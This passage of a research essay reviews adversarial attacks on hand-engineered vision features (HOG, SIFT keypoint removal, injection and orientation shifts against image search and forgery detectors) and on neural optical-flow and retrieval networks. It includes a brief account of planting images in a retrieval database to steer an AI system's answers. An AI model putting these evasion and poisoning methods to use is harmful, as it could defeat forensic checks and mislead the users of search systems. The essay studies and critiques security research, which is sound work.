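Normalising small blocks avoids the problem that probably affected HP's webcam, because a bright wall behind a person affects only the blocks it touches. But it can also give a barely visible edge in a dark corner the same numbers as a sharp edge in daylight.

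### Templates and springs

The simplest HOG detector slides a window across the picture and gives each window's descriptor to a linear classifier. Each of the classifier's weights corresponds to one edge direction at one place in the window, so together they form a template that roughly outlines the object.

One template copes badly with objects that bend or vary in shape. The part-based detector that Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues (2013) describe in *Visual Object Detection with Deformable Part Models* therefore uses a coarse template for the whole object, called the root, and eight finer ones for parts such as a head or shoulder. The parts can move, but the score falls as they move away from their usual places, as if springs joined them to the root:

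score = F₀·h(p₀) + F₁·h(p₁) + … + F₈·h(p₈) − (c₁ + … + c₈) + b

Here h(p) is the list of HOG numbers at position p, each F is a template's list of weights, each c is the penalty for stretching one spring, and b is a constant. The penalty grows roughly with the square of the distance, so moving a part twice as far roughly quadruples it. For every position of the root, the program finds the part positions that give the highest score. This lets it recognise a person with a tilted head, but it also makes the program search every piece of background for the most person-like arrangement. Separate models cover very different views, such as the front and side of a bicycle.

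A person wrote HOG's formula, and training data determined the detector's templates and springs. During training, the program repeatedly collected background windows that the current model scored too highly, added them to the training set and refitted the model. The detector had therefore already been retrained on its false alarms, an obvious repair, before anyone measured its remaining errors.

The simple limit on how far an attacker can move a linear score applies here to the HOG features, not directly to the pixels. *Why do linear SVMs trained on HOG features perform so well?* (2014) shows that a linear classifier on HOG features behaves much like a quadratic classifier on pixels, which also weighs products of pairs of pixels.

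### Sea water that matched a car

Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues began *HOGgles* (2013) with a photograph in which the part-based detector had mistaken sea water for a car. To learn why, they set out to turn the HOG descriptor back into a picture.

No formula can recover the exact picture from its HOG descriptor, because many pictures have the same descriptor. Their program instead used about a million samples to learn roughly a thousand pairs, each made up of a small piece of picture and its HOG numbers. To invert a new descriptor, the program found a few pairs whose HOG numbers added up to approximately that descriptor, then added up the matching pieces of picture. This took less than two seconds.

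They used it on the detector's highest-scoring false alarms in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs with labelled objects. The mistakes made little sense in the photographs, where the chair detector had picked out buses and the person detector cherries. In the inverted pictures, the same windows looked like chairs and people.

Vondrick and colleagues concluded that "the features are to blame". If a bus and a chair have nearly the same descriptor, a classifier that receives only the descriptor has little information to distinguish them. A better learning method or more photographs would probably not remove the error, so the detector would need a new feature. The detector had already trained on its own false alarms, which supports their conclusion.

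Another of their examples is a photograph of a man in a dark room. A person sees only the man, but the inverted HOG descriptor also shows the wall behind him, a lamp post and a chair, because normalisation scaled up their faint edges. A detector that uses HOG therefore has to deal with clutter that the photographer may not have known was there.

To estimate how much information HOG loses, Vondrick and colleagues had people classify image windows from their inverted HOG descriptors. They took about 5,000 windows per category from the detector's top detections and asked 25 people whether each window contained the object. They measured the results by average precision, which involves ranking the windows from most to least likely, then working down the list and recording what share of the windows so far contain the object. A perfect ranking scores 1. Since about 20% of the windows were correct,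 a random ranking would score about 0.2.

| Category in Vondrick and colleagues' study | Detector using HOG | People shown inverted HOG | People shown the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Cat | 0.58 | 0.78 | not tested |
| Car | 0.87 | 0.83 | not tested |
| Person | 0.79 | 0.69 | not tested |

People identified chairs almost perfectly from photographs, but only a little better than the detector from inverted HOG descriptors. Vondrick and colleagues treated people as an ideal learning method and inferred that the detector was already close to the best performance possible with HOG.

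This is weaker evidence than it looks. An ideal learner should never do worse than the detector, yet the human judges did worse on cars and clearly worse on people. Vondrick and colleagues suggest that humans tend to imagine people in abstract drawings. The choice of windows, however, favoured the judges, since many were included because the detector had got them wrong. On cats, the judges did so much better than the detector that the classifier must share the blame with the feature.

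The inverted pictures also reproduce the descriptor imperfectly. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images*, compared the descriptor of an inverted picture with the original descriptor. The error was 60.1% for the HOGgles program and 36.6% for their own slower method. Chiu and Fritz (2015), in *See the Difference*, compared inverted pictures with the original photographs and found a correlation of 0.409 for HOGgles and 0.760 for their own method. People might have scored above 0.63 on chairs with a better inversion, so some of the gap between 0.63 and 0.96 probably comes from the tool rather than from HOG.

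The tool could also add details that were not in the descriptor. HOG doesn't explicitly record colour, but when Vondrick and colleagues trained a colour version of their program, it often coloured grass and sky correctly. It could do this only by learning which colours usually go with which edges. The tool may likewise have filled in vague descriptors with shapes that are common in photographs, which may explain some of the striking resemblance between false alarms and real objects.

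Despite these doubts, their prediction about how to fix HOG's false alarms held up, since researchers fixed them mainly by abandoning HOG. *Visualizing Object Detection Features*, the longer journal version, notes that recent advances in recognition came from learning with richer features.

Its designers could have predicted this kind of error in general terms. They had chosen to make the descriptor discard positions within a cell and the absolute strength of edges, so some things that are not people will have a person's descriptor. Tatu, Lauze and colleagues (2011) were already asking how often pictures from two categories share a descriptor, in *Exploring the representation capabilities of the HOG descriptor*. But nobody could easily have predicted the error with cherries from the formula. To find it, Vondrick and colleagues had to run the detector on thousands of photographs, and they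 then had to build a second program to explain the results.

### Reading HOG diagrams

HOG is legible in the sense that a person can state every step and work through an example by hand. For years, researchers also had a standard diagram of its output, which draws a small star of lines in each cell to show edge strength in each direction. Vondrick and colleagues tested how much people could learn from these diagrams.

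Vondrick and colleagues took 2,000 image windows, each containing an object from one of 20 categories, and asked people recruited online to name the object from its HOG diagram. Random guesses would be right 5% of the time. The participants, who had completed a training course and passed a test, were right 19.1% of the time. MIT doctoral students in computer vision, whom the researchers describe as experts in HOG, were right 23.3% of the time. The students recognised two-thirds of the television screens and 44% of the bicycles, whose wheels make a distinctive pattern, but none of the sheep or sofas.

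The students' expertise helped very little. To foresee a detector's mistakes, a person needs to know how the software computes the numbers and also be able to tell what a particular set of numbers represents. The online participants, who presumably knew nothing about HOG, did much better with inverted pictures, naming 38.3% of the objects.

Inverted pictures were also of some use for predicting detector performance. The part-based detector tended to perform best on the categories that people recognised most often in these pictures, with a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A designer could have used the pictures to guess in advance that some categories would give the detector trouble.

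However, this insight came from a tool that learned from data, and such tools also work on networks. Vondrick and colleagues used theirs to recover rough shapes and colours from a late layer of a network. Mahendran and Vedaldi expected networks to be considerably harder to invert than HOG, but found they were not. With suitable settings, the error stayed between 10% and 20% even for the deepest layers. HOG's formula is far easier to explain than a network's weights, but this advantage mostly disappears when trying to understand a particular output.

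### Noise computed against a network

HOG probably doesn't filter out adversarial noise, though it seems reasonable to expect that it would. The noise is faint and varies from pixel to pixel, while HOG adds up edges over whole cells and sorts them into a few broad directions. Hsain and colleagues tested HOG with attacks transferred from VGG16 and strongly rejected the idea that it filters out the noise, but several of their numbers don't support that conclusion.

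They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, enlarged from 32 by 32 to 64 by 64 pixels. They tried eight HOG settings and four classical classifiers against two attacks. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, while projected gradient descent started from a random change and took ten smaller steps within the same overall limit. With changes limited to 4 brightness levels out of 255, the single-step attack cut accuracy by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its original value, depending on the classifier and settings.

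The original values are a problem because they come from the pictures the classifiers had trained on. Hsain and colleagues defend this choice by saying they wanted to measure the drop in accuracy rather than the accuracy itself. But a classifier that has memorised its training pictures can lose accuracy simply because the pictures no longer match the ones it memorised. For one HOG setting, Hsain and colleagues also report results on held-out pictures, which can be used to check for this.

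| Classifier using HOG, in Hsain and colleagues' study | Training pictures, unaltered | Held-out pictures, unaltered | Training pictures, 4-level attack | Training pictures, 8-level attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 54.3% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 13.9% |
| Decision tree | 35.2% | 23.4% | 20.8% | 14.9% |
| Linear SVM | 42.0% | 41.3% | 27.4% | 17.7% |
| Kernel (nonlinear) SVM | 74.3% | 33.4% | 31.0% | 13.2% |

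The nearest-neighbour classifier labels a picture by a vote among the three most similar training pictures, so when the picture is itself in the training set, one of the three votes is always correct. The weaker attack reduced its accuracy on training pictures from 54.3% to 30.4%, but its accuracy on new pictures with no attack was only 26.9%. Most or all of the drop could therefore come from losing the advantage of having memorised the picture. The same is true of the kernel SVM, which fell from 74.3% to 31.0% but scored only 33.4% on new pictures. These figures also don't show that the two classifiers resist the attack, because they might do much worse on attacked pictures from outside the training set.

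The linear SVM gives cleaner evidence. It scored almost the same on training and held-out pictures, so it had memorised very little. The 4-level attack still cut its accuracy from 42.0% to 27.4%. Guessing would give 10%, so the attack removed nearly half of the classifier's advantage over guessing.

The 8-level attack is even stronger evidence that transferred noise damages HOG classifiers. The attacked pictures were altered copies of training pictures, yet all four classifiers scored well below their accuracy on new, unaltered pictures. Losing the benefit of memorization could not have lowered their accuracy that far.

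This may be because of how HOG measures and normalises edges. It measures an edge by subtracting one pixel from another, so an attacker who raises one by 4 levels and lowers the other by 4 changes the difference by 8. That hardly matters beside a sharp edge of 100 levels, but in a plain stretch of sky, where neighbouring pixels differ by 2 or 3 levels, the change can determine the edge's direction. Normalisation then scales the result up. In the setting shown in the table, each block was a single cell, so a nearly blank cell counted for as much as one with a strong outline.

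Larger blocks should therefore help, because the software then scales a blank cell by the same divisor as its stronger neighbours, and they did help three of the four classifiers. With blocks of 3 by 3 cells, the linear SVM lost 27% of its accuracy under the 4-level attack instead of 35%. The kernel SVM lost 31% instead of 58%, although memorisation makes that comparison unreliable. The decision tree did worse, losing 51% instead of 41%, which contradicts Hsain and colleagues' statement that large blocks gave the best results for every classifier.

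Enlarging the photographs may have made HOG unusually vulnerable. Doubling a picture's size adds pixels but no detail, so neighbouring pixels become more alike, and the attacker could add noise finer than anything in the original. A photograph taken at full resolution has more real detail, so the same noise might have less effect. Slightly blurring the pictures first might help, but Hsain and colleagues did not try this, and they cite earlier work in which HOG classifiers were sensitive to blur.

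They also did not add random noise of the same size for comparison. Vondrick and colleagues had already described HOG as "highly sensitive to noise", so random noise might have done much of the same damage. If so, the results would show that HOG is sensitive to noise in general, and would provide little evidence about whether it shares a specific weakness with VGG16.

Surprisingly, the single-step attack did more harm than the ten-step attack in all 32 combinations of classifier and setting, although the ten-step attack was far stronger against VGG16 itself. Hsain and colleagues suggest that the ten-step attack exploits details peculiar to VGG16, which HOG then discards. But the same reversal occurred with AlexNet, the study's second network, which doesn't use HOG, so HOG isn't needed to explain the result. AlexNet's accuracy was about 83% under the ten-step attack and 77% under the single-step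 attack. The ten-step attack may have fitted VGG16 too closely to transfer well to other models. It may also have changed the images less overall, since the single-step attack moves almost every pixel by the full budget and the ten-step attack doesn't have to.

Hsain and colleagues also report an average cosine similarity of 0.83 between altered and original pictures at a budget of 8 levels, and take this as a sign that the changes were hard to notice. But changing every pixel by 8 levels in a picture of ordinary brightness should leave a similarity above 0.99. A value of 0.83 would normally mean changes about two-thirds as large as the brightness values, which anyone would notice. AlexNet would be unlikely to keep most of its accuracy under changes that large, so the mistake is more likely to be in the similarity figure than in the attacks.

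Other researchers have reported good results against adversarial images with systems that include HOG. *Lateralized Learning for Multi-Class Visual Classification Tasks* (Siddique, Browne and Grimshaw, 2023) describes a system that uses HOG and SIFT features to analyse both the parts of an image and the whole. On photographs of 200 kinds of bird, it beat several deep networks by 1.36% to 49.22% on adversarial images. But it also beat them by 19.05% to 41.02% on ordinary images, so it already had a large lead without adversarial noise. Its design differs from the networks' in many ways, and the comparison doesn't show how much HOG contributed.

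### Attacking HOG itself

To attack a HOG detector directly, an attacker would work out how each pixel affects the detector's score. HOG sorts edges into bins, which hinders this less than the thresholds in Viola–Jones do. Each pixel adds its edge strength to a bin, so making an edge slightly stronger or weaker changes the total even if the edge stays in the same bin. The attacker therefore nearly always has a gradient to follow.

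Computing HOG's derivatives took some time to become practical. Vondrick and colleagues tried to invert HOG by changing pixels slightly and estimating the effect on the descriptor, but got poor results. Two years later, Chiu and Fritz showed that almost every step in HOG has a derivative that software can compute exactly. Their version left out the normalisation of local blocks, though they say it could be included. Mahendran and Vedaldi rewrote HOG as a small convolutional network with fixed weights. Its output was numerically indistinguishable from the standard software's, and it also provided the derivatives.

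Both pairs of researchers built most of what an attacker would need, though neither set out to attack anything. Chiu and Fritz used the derivatives to rotate a three-dimensional model of a chair until its HOG descriptor matched that of the chair in a photograph. They estimated the viewing direction to within a quarter-turn for 58.85% of chairs, compared with 47.33% for the earlier method they started from. Mahendran and Vedaldi generated pictures that scored as highly as possible on the templates of HOG detectors. An attacker who wanted a detector to miss a pedestrian could use the same method to lower the score, while keeping every pixel within a few levels of its original value.

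Published measurements of such attacks are harder to find. Hsain and colleagues cite a study by Mohammed and others that directly attacked nine HOG-based classifiers of orthopaedic disease and found them substantially vulnerable, but they don't give its error rates. Their own transferred attack is a rough guide, since a well-made direct attack with the same budget should do at least as much harm. At 8 levels, the transferred attack brought the kernel SVM to within about three percentage points of guessing.

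Tatu and colleagues may have made the first direct attack on HOG in 2011, two years before the first adversarial examples for deep networks, although they presented it as a study of what HOG can represent. They altered one picture until its HOG descriptor matched that of another, while keeping its own appearance. Any classifier that relies on the descriptor alone must then give both pictures the same label, however well it was trained. The method worked when the areas that HOG summarises barely overlapped, and became less successful as the overlap grew. Dalal and Triggs had chosen overlapping blocks because the overlap improved detection, and it probably also made HOG harder to deceive in this way.

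## SIFT keypoints: hiding images from search and forensic tools

HOG describes every part of a window. SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) records edges in much the same way, but usually only around distinctive spots called keypoints. An attacker can therefore target either the selection of keypoints or their descriptions, and researchers published attacks on both from 2009 until at least 2018. These attacks mattered in practice because image search systems used SIFT to catch pirated pictures and forensic software used it to detect doctored ones.

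### How SIFT finds and matches keypoints

*Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (Lowe, 2004) gives every step of the method and its settings. The software first blurs the picture by increasing amounts and subtracts each blurred copy from the next. Each resulting layer responds to light or dark blobs of about one size. The software then compares every point with its 26 neighbours, eight in its own layer and nine each in the layers above and below. A point becomes a candidate only if its value is higher than all of theirs or lower than all of theirs. Because the layers cover many sizes, the software can find the same spot whether the object is near or far.

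Two thresholds then remove unreliable candidates. The first discards points with contrast below 0.03, on a brightness scale of 0 to 1. The second discards points on straight edges, because a little noise can shift them along the edge. In one small photograph, the first threshold cut 832 candidates to 729, and the second cut those to 536.

Next, the software gives each keypoint a dominant orientation. It sorts the edge directions around the point into 36 bins of 10 degrees, and the fullest bin sets the orientation. The software then measures everything relative to that direction, so turning the picture barely changes the result. The descriptor covers eight edge directions in each cell of a 4 by 4 grid, which makes 128 numbers. As in HOG, normalisation and a cap of 0.2 reduce the influence of lighting.

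To match two pictures, the software takes each keypoint in one and finds the keypoint in the other with the closest descriptor. It accepts the match only if the distance between the two descriptors is at most 0.8 times the distance to the second-closest. In Lowe's tests, this rule removed 90% of the false matches and lost fewer than 5% of the correct ones. In Lowe's system for recognising objects, each accepted match votes for a position, size and rotation of the object, and three agreeing votes can be enough to recognise it. A picture of 500 by 500 pixels has about 2,000 keypoints, so the system can recognise an object even if most of them fail to match.

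### Robustness and security

Lowe tested SIFT on pictures that software had rotated, shrunk, stretched, brightened or covered in random noise. Such tests measure robustness, which is the ability to cope with changes that nobody chose in order to defeat the system. Security is the ability to cope with someone who has studied the system and chooses the changes accordingly. *Challenging the Security of CBIR Systems* complained that many publications had shown image search to be robust against piracy, but none had asked whether it was secure. (CBIR stands for content-based image retrieval, or searching with a picture instead of words.)

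In the tests, Lowe found that when matching failed under noise, it was mainly because the software had not detected the keypoint again at the same location and scale. The descriptors were more reliable. This was a hint for attackers, and the first published attack targeted keypoint detection.

### Removing keypoints

In *Secure and Robust SIFT*, Hsu, Lu and Pei (2009) removed keypoints by exploiting the rule that a keypoint must have a higher value than all its neighbours. If the value at a keypoint is 8 and the value at its strongest neighbour is 7, a small change to the pixels can bring both to 7.5. Neither value then exceeds the other, so the keypoint disappears. On three test images, they measured how much image quality fell as they removed between 10% and 90% of the keypoints.

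They also proposed fixing this by transforming the picture with a secret key before looking for keypoints, so that a pirate without the key could not tell where the keypoints would be. The keyed version still found almost all the altered copies in a database of 1,940 modified images.

In *Understanding the Security and Robustness of SIFT*, Do, Kijak and colleagues (2010) found the attack alarming and tested it on a realistic search system. They indexed 100,000 Flickr photographs, which produced about 103 million descriptors. They then attacked 1,000 of the photographs at seven strengths and searched for the originals, which the system found every time.

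| Attack by Do and colleagues, average per picture | Keypoints before | Deleted | Newly created | Keypoints after | Typical change to a pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest setting | 1,034 | 149 | 109 | 994 | 0.7 levels |
| Strongest setting | 1,034 | 871 | 605 | 768 | 6 levels |

(The last column converts their signal-to-noise ratios to the usual scale of 0 to 255. It averages over the whole picture, so the changes close to a keypoint were larger.)

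The table shows why the attack failed. Flattening one peak concentrates the change in a few pixels, which tends to raise a new peak next to the old one. Hsu and colleagues had counted the keypoints they deleted but not the ones they created. The new keypoints were usually so close to the old ones that their surroundings overlapped, which made their descriptors similar enough to match. Do and colleagues concluded that the attack mostly moved keypoints instead of removing them.

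They warned that their result did not prove SIFT secure, and their paper *Deluding Image Recognition in SIFT-based CBIR Systems*, published the same year, showed that it wasn't. They hid pictures from a search of 100,000 images by removing keypoints and forging new ones at the same time. To remove a keypoint, they lowered its contrast below Lowe's threshold with as little visible damage as possible. To forge one, they raised the contrast at a chosen spot until SIFT accepted it as a keypoint. A forged keypoint's descriptor doesn't correspond to anything in the original picture, so it doesn't help the search find that picture.

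### Turning keypoints

The next attack left keypoints where they were. Every number in a SIFT descriptor depends on the dominant orientation, so an attacker who changes the orientation changes all 128 numbers. In *Enlarging hacker's toolbox* (2012), Do and colleagues trained support vector machines to learn what small pattern to add around a keypoint to turn its orientation. This lowered the number of matches, again with 100,000 pictures. Doërr notes in *Content Fingerprinting and Security*, a set of slides from the media company Technicolor, that turning the orientation by 90 degrees does the most damage.

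Keypoint orientation allows a rare direct comparison between robustness to random noise and security against deliberate changes. In Lowe's tests, random noise of up to 10% of the brightness range, typically about 15 levels, left the orientation correct for 95% of the keypoints that SIFT still found. The deliberate changes of 2012 could turn the orientation, although they were only slightly larger, typically about 16 levels in the altered areas, judging by a signal-to-noise figure that other researchers later quoted.

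### Missing keypoints as evidence

Forensic analysts use SIFT to find copy-move forgeries, in which someone copies part of a picture and pastes it elsewhere in the same picture. Amerini, Ballan and colleagues (2011) describe a detector in *A SIFT-based forensic method for copy-move attack detection and transformation recovery*, with pictures used as court evidence in mind. The detector compares a picture's keypoints with one another, because a copied region has nearly the same descriptors as its source, even if it has been rotated or resized. It then groups the matching keypoints by position and reports a forgery if at least four matches link two groups.

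A forger therefore has to break enough matches to leave fewer than four, and removing either of a match's two keypoints breaks it. Amerini, Barni and colleagues (2013) showed how to do this in *Counter-forensics of SIFT-based copy-move detection by means of keypoint classification*. They called SIFT's two thresholds its "principal vulnerability", since a slight edit can push a real keypoint below a threshold or a false one above it. They sorted keypoints by whether the surroundings were flat, contained an edge or were full of detail. Their program lightly smoothed the area around every keypoint, then used one kind of edit on the surviving keypoints near edges and another on the other survivors. After each round of edits, it also checked for new keypoints and attacked those, which solved the problem that had defeated the first attack. The edits worked against more than one version of the SIFT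 software, so switching to another version would not have been a reliable fix.

But a picture of foliage or brickwork with no keypoints looks suspicious, because SIFT normally finds many in such areas. *Removal and injection of keypoints for SIFT-based copy-move counter-forensics* (2013) pointed this out and described ways to hide the removal by adding false keypoints. One picture started with 73 keypoints and had none after removal and 35 after injection. Only one of the injected version's 12 matches with the original linked the right places. In another picture, a forger's duplicate of a statue left two matches after removal and three after injection, still below the detector's threshold of four. Injection was only a partial disguise, because the five methods had average injection rates of about 11% to 28% over 1,338 pictures, which usually left far fewer keypoints than before removal.

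At that time, an analyst could only look for gaps in the keypoints by eye. *Forensic Analysis of SIFT Keypoint Removal and Injection* (2014) automated the search with three detectors for textured areas where keypoints were missing or oddly spread. The detectors also exposed forgeries with injected false keypoints.

Caldelli, Amerini and Costanzo responded a year later with *SIFT Match Removal and Keypoint Preservation Through Dominant Orientation Shift*, which again altered keypoint orientations. They replaced the square of pixels around one keypoint in each match with a similar-looking square from another photograph. The new square also contained a keypoint, but its orientation differed by about 10 degrees, enough to move it into the next of Lowe's bins. On ten forged pictures, about 82% of the matched keypoints survived, but only 5.5% of the matches did. Eight of the ten had fewer than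 four matches left. The typical change within a replaced square was about 4 levels, much less than in the 2012 orientation attack.

Caldelli and colleagues attribute the broken matches to the shift in orientation, but that may not fully explain them. Lowe counted orientations as correct if they were within 15 degrees, and replacing the pixels changes the descriptor even if the orientation stays the same. Caldelli and colleagues did not test replacement squares with an unchanged orientation, which would have separated the two effects. They also did not run the 2014 detectors on their pictures, so it's unclear whether keeping 82% of the keypoints is enough to look normal.

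In *Sift keypoint removal via convex relaxation*, Cheng, Li and Zhou (2015) reported a way to remove keypoints without seriously damaging the picture. *Fooling Image Search Engine*, a 2018 talk at the hacker conference DEF CON China, covered both removing and injecting keypoints. It also described surrounding a picture with a frame of small elements designed to produce keypoints.

### Attacks on learned image search

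By then, networks were replacing SIFT in image search. A typical network turns a whole picture into one descriptor, and the search returns the pictures with the closest descriptors. *Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks on Deep Feature-based Retrieval with GAN* (2019) said the robustness of these descriptors had been "largely overlooked". Do and colleagues had made a similar complaint about the security of SIFT nine years earlier.

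In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Queries?*, Liu, Zhao and Larson (2019) tested both kinds of search on about 5,000 photographs, using 55 pictures of Oxford buildings as queries. They scored each query's results by average precision, the ranking measure from the HOG experiments, and reported the mean over all queries, out of 100.

| Change to the query picture in Liu and colleagues' test | SIFT search | Network search |
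|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 78.4 |
| Keypoint removal by lowering contrast | 53.8 | not tested |
| The same removal plus local smoothing | 42.5 | not tested |
| Local smoothing plus forged keypoints | 41.2 | not tested |
| Attack computed against the network | 40.9 | 3.9 |

The direct attack on the network removed 95% of its score, while the best attack designed for SIFT removed 22%. Removing keypoints by lowering their contrast did not reduce the score by itself, as Do and colleagues would have expected. Forging keypoints alone did not reduce it either, leaving it at 54.2. Among the SIFT attacks, only the two combinations that included local smoothing lowered the score. Liu and colleagues give no result for smoothing alone, so it may account for most of the drop.

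The gap between the two systems is probably smaller than it looks from these numbers. The attack on the network damaged the pictures more, leaving a structural similarity to the originals of 0.74 (1 means identical), compared with 0.92 for the combination of smoothing and forged keypoints. The network attack also adjusted the pixels to move the final descriptor as far as possible, while the SIFT attacks only disturbed keypoints, which affects the search indirectly. An attack that directly lowered the SIFT search's score might have done much better.

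When the researchers transferred the network attack to the SIFT search, it did as much harm as the best attack made for SIFT. They didn't test random noise on SIFT, so ordinary image damage may explain part of this. It doesn't explain the network's collapse, since random noise of about the same visible severity only reduced the network's score from 74.4 to 71.5 in a version of the test that used whole pictures.

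SIFT search still has a structural advantage over the network. It compares hundreds of descriptors, each covering a small area, so an attacker has to spoil many of them separately, whereas the network produces a single descriptor that depends on the whole picture. This advantage may have little to do with legibility, because some networks also use keypoints. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* (2025) studied learned keypoint finders that robots use to build maps, and described them as considerably robust and harder to attack than image classifiers.

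An attacker can also make a network return chosen results, as Tolias, Radenovic and Chum showed in *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack* (2019). They wanted to protect the privacy of people who search with pictures. Their program altered a photograph of a flower until its descriptor matched that of a different, hidden picture, much as others had done with HOG descriptors in 2011. When they knew the network and how it combined its values, searching with the altered photograph gave results as good as searching with the hidden picture. The simplest version of the attack took about two seconds.

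Tolias and colleagues' method almost completely failed on a network they had not used to compute the attack. On photographs of Paris, the score dropped from 54.0 with the real query to 6.6 with the altered flower. But Liu and colleagues found that an attack computed against one network could still ruin searches made with another, cutting the score from 74.4 to 2.9. These results are compatible because Liu and colleagues only needed to push a descriptor away from its proper place, in any direction, while Tolias and colleagues had to match one particular descriptor, which another network puts somewhere else. The two networks in Liu and colleagues' test also shared part of their design.

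Newer attacks on learned search can transfer well to models other than the one used to compute them. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026) describes an attack on systems that match pictures to captions. One version succeeded every time on the model used to compute it and 73% to 95% of the time on three others. The attack counted as successful if the correct item lost first place, and the paper warns that the item may have dropped only to second or third.

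An attacker can also plant a picture in the database instead of altering the query. *FAIRP* (2026) studied AI systems that look up pictures before answering a question. When the system retrieved only one picture, a single planted image was enough to affect both the top result and the answer. SIFT search had a similar weakness. Doërr describes a 2012 attack that inserted a small picture, dense with keypoints, to steer the search towards an item the attacker chose.

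Defences are also starting to resemble the forensic detectors of 2014 by looking for the unusual pattern that an attack leaves behind. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) scans a database for items that rank near the top for suspiciously many searches, then removes or demotes them.

### Did the repairs last?

SIFT's legible features mostly led to a longer exchange between attackers and defenders. Every attack on SIFT started from something Lowe had published: the comparison with 26 neighbours, the contrast threshold or the 10-degree orientation bins. A designer could have foreseen the attacks in outline, because Lowe introduced the thresholds to remove points that small changes would upset. Lowe was worried about noise, but an attacker can use the same thresholds to work out how much to change a good point so that SIFT discards it.

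Legibility did make diagnosis fast. Within about a year, Do and colleagues could explain why the first attack failed by counting keypoints and measuring how far they had moved. But the explanation also showed what a better attack would need, and they published one almost immediately. Similarly, a method designed to avoid the forensic detectors' main clue appeared a year after the detectors did.

Hsu and colleagues addressed the problem more generally with a secret key, which kept attackers from knowing what the software would measure. Keeping the key secret was not enough, so in *Secure and robust sift with resistance to chosen-plaintext attack* (2010) they proposed a version meant to withstand attackers who can feed in pictures of their choice. Doërr, whose verdict was "No ideal security fix yet", judged that such methods offered no provable security. Ordinary cryptographic hashing was no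 substitute, because resizing or compressing a picture slightly changes its descriptors, and the slightest change produces a completely different hash. Searching encrypted data was too slow.

Another question in the slides is whether any of this matters in practice or is "only an academic mind game". The published exchange can't settle that, since much of it came from a few researchers who worked on both attacks and detectors. Amerini and Caldelli co-wrote the papers on the 2011 detector, the 2013 attacks and the 2014 detectors, as well as the 2015 reply. None of these experiments shows how often real forgers or pirates used such methods.

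Engineers have had other reasons to move away from SIFT. *Full Stack Navigation, Mapping, and Planning for the Lunar Autonomy Challenge* (2026) uses SuperPoint, a network that finds and describes keypoints, because it copes well with changes in light and viewpoint. That robustness doesn't show how well SuperPoint would resist an attacker who had studied it.

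## Optical flow: classical methods against neural networks

Optical flow records how far every pixel moved, horizontally and vertically, between two frames of a video, whereas SIFT follows only distinctive points. A car can use optical flow to tell which parts of a scene are moving, and a small drone can use it to detect that it is drifting. Hand-engineered methods calculated optical flow for more than three decades before neural networks replaced them. A 2019 experiment suggested that the older methods could withstand an attack that caused severe errors in some of the networks. The result is weaker evidence for the older methods than it looks, but the effort to explain it led to an unusually successful fix for the vulnerability.

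### One equation, two unknowns

Most classical methods assume brightness constancy, meaning that a point keeps the same brightness as it moves. If a point at (x, y) moves by (u, v) between frame t and the next frame, then

I(x, y, t) = I(x + u, y + v, t + 1),

where I is the brightness. For small movements, this is approximately

a × u + b × v + c = 0.

Here a and b are the rates at which brightness changes to the right and downwards, and c is the change in that pixel's brightness from one frame to the next. Suppose brightness rises by 10 levels per pixel to the right and stays constant vertically, and the pixel darkens by 20 levels. Then 10u = 20, so the pattern moved 2 pixels to the right, but v could be anything because b is zero.

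Someone who watches a long straight edge through a small hole can tell how far it moves at right angles to its length, but not how far it slides along its length. This is the aperture problem. Repeating patterns cause a similar problem. If a fence has posts 10 pixels apart and shifts by 10 pixels, it looks as if it hasn't moved. A larger hole helps in both cases if it reveals a corner or some other detail that occurs only once.

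The Lucas–Kanade method assumes that all the pixels in a small window share one movement, which gives many equations for the same two unknowns. Variational methods instead choose the flow for the whole picture at once, so as to minimise

brightness mismatch + λ × roughness.

The first part adds up the violations of brightness constancy. The second, the smoothness term, penalises differences in flow between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The smoothness term spreads the motion measured at a corner into nearby areas where the image alone can't determine it. Over ground with no texture, a, b and c are all close to zero, so there is little measured motion to spread, which is a problem for aircraft that navigate by tracking the ground.

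Researchers usually score a method by its average end-point error, the average distance in pixels between the estimated and true movements. If a point moved by (3, 4) pixels and the method reports no movement, the error at that point is 5 pixels.

### A patch that upset half the picture

In *Attacking Optical Flow*, Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019) tested five networks and two classical methods. Two of the networks, FlowNetC and FlowNet2, have an encoder–decoder design, which shrinks the frames through many layers to a coarse summary and then expands this into a flow field. The other three, SpyNet, PWC-Net and Back2Future, use a spatial pyramid, an idea from classical methods. These networks estimate large movements on a tiny copy of each frame, then correct the estimate on progressively larger copies. The classical methods were LDOF, which uses the rates of change of brightness, and EpicFlow,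 which starts from scattered matches between the frames.

For each network, Ranjan and colleagues computed a round adversarial patch intended to reverse the estimated motion. They adjusted the pattern to minimise the cosine of the angle between the flow vectors before and after adding the patch. Because they used the network's own output without the patch as the reference, they could use about 32,000 unlabelled frames of road video. They pasted the patch in the same place in both frames of each pair, as if it were stuck to the windscreen.

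They also computed a "universal" patch against FlowNet2 and PWC-Net together and tested it on all seven methods. The patch covered at most about 1% of the image and moved as if attached to a stationary object in the street. The scores come from KITTI 2015, a set of road scenes filmed from a car.

| Method tested by Ranjan and colleagues | Error without a patch | Direct attack, patch on 4.8% of the picture | Universal patch |
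|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 14.56 | 95.32 | 86.12 |
| FlowNet2 | 11.90 | 59.58 | 36.13 |
| SpyNet | 20.26 | 21.00 | 20.39 |
| PWC-Net | 11.03 | 12.52 | 11.01 |
| Back2Future | 17.49 | 18.43 | 17.44 |
| LDOF (classical) | 9.20 | not tested | 9.17 |
| EpicFlow (classical) | 4.52 | not tested | 4.66 |

FlowNetC's error rose more than sixfold. Even a patch covering 0.1% of the picture doubled the error, to 29.07. The damage also spread well beyond the patch. In one example, a patch covering about 0.5% of the picture disrupted the flow in about half of the picture. The universal patch worked on FlowNetC when printed and placed in a real scene, but it stopped working when a person stood in front of it.

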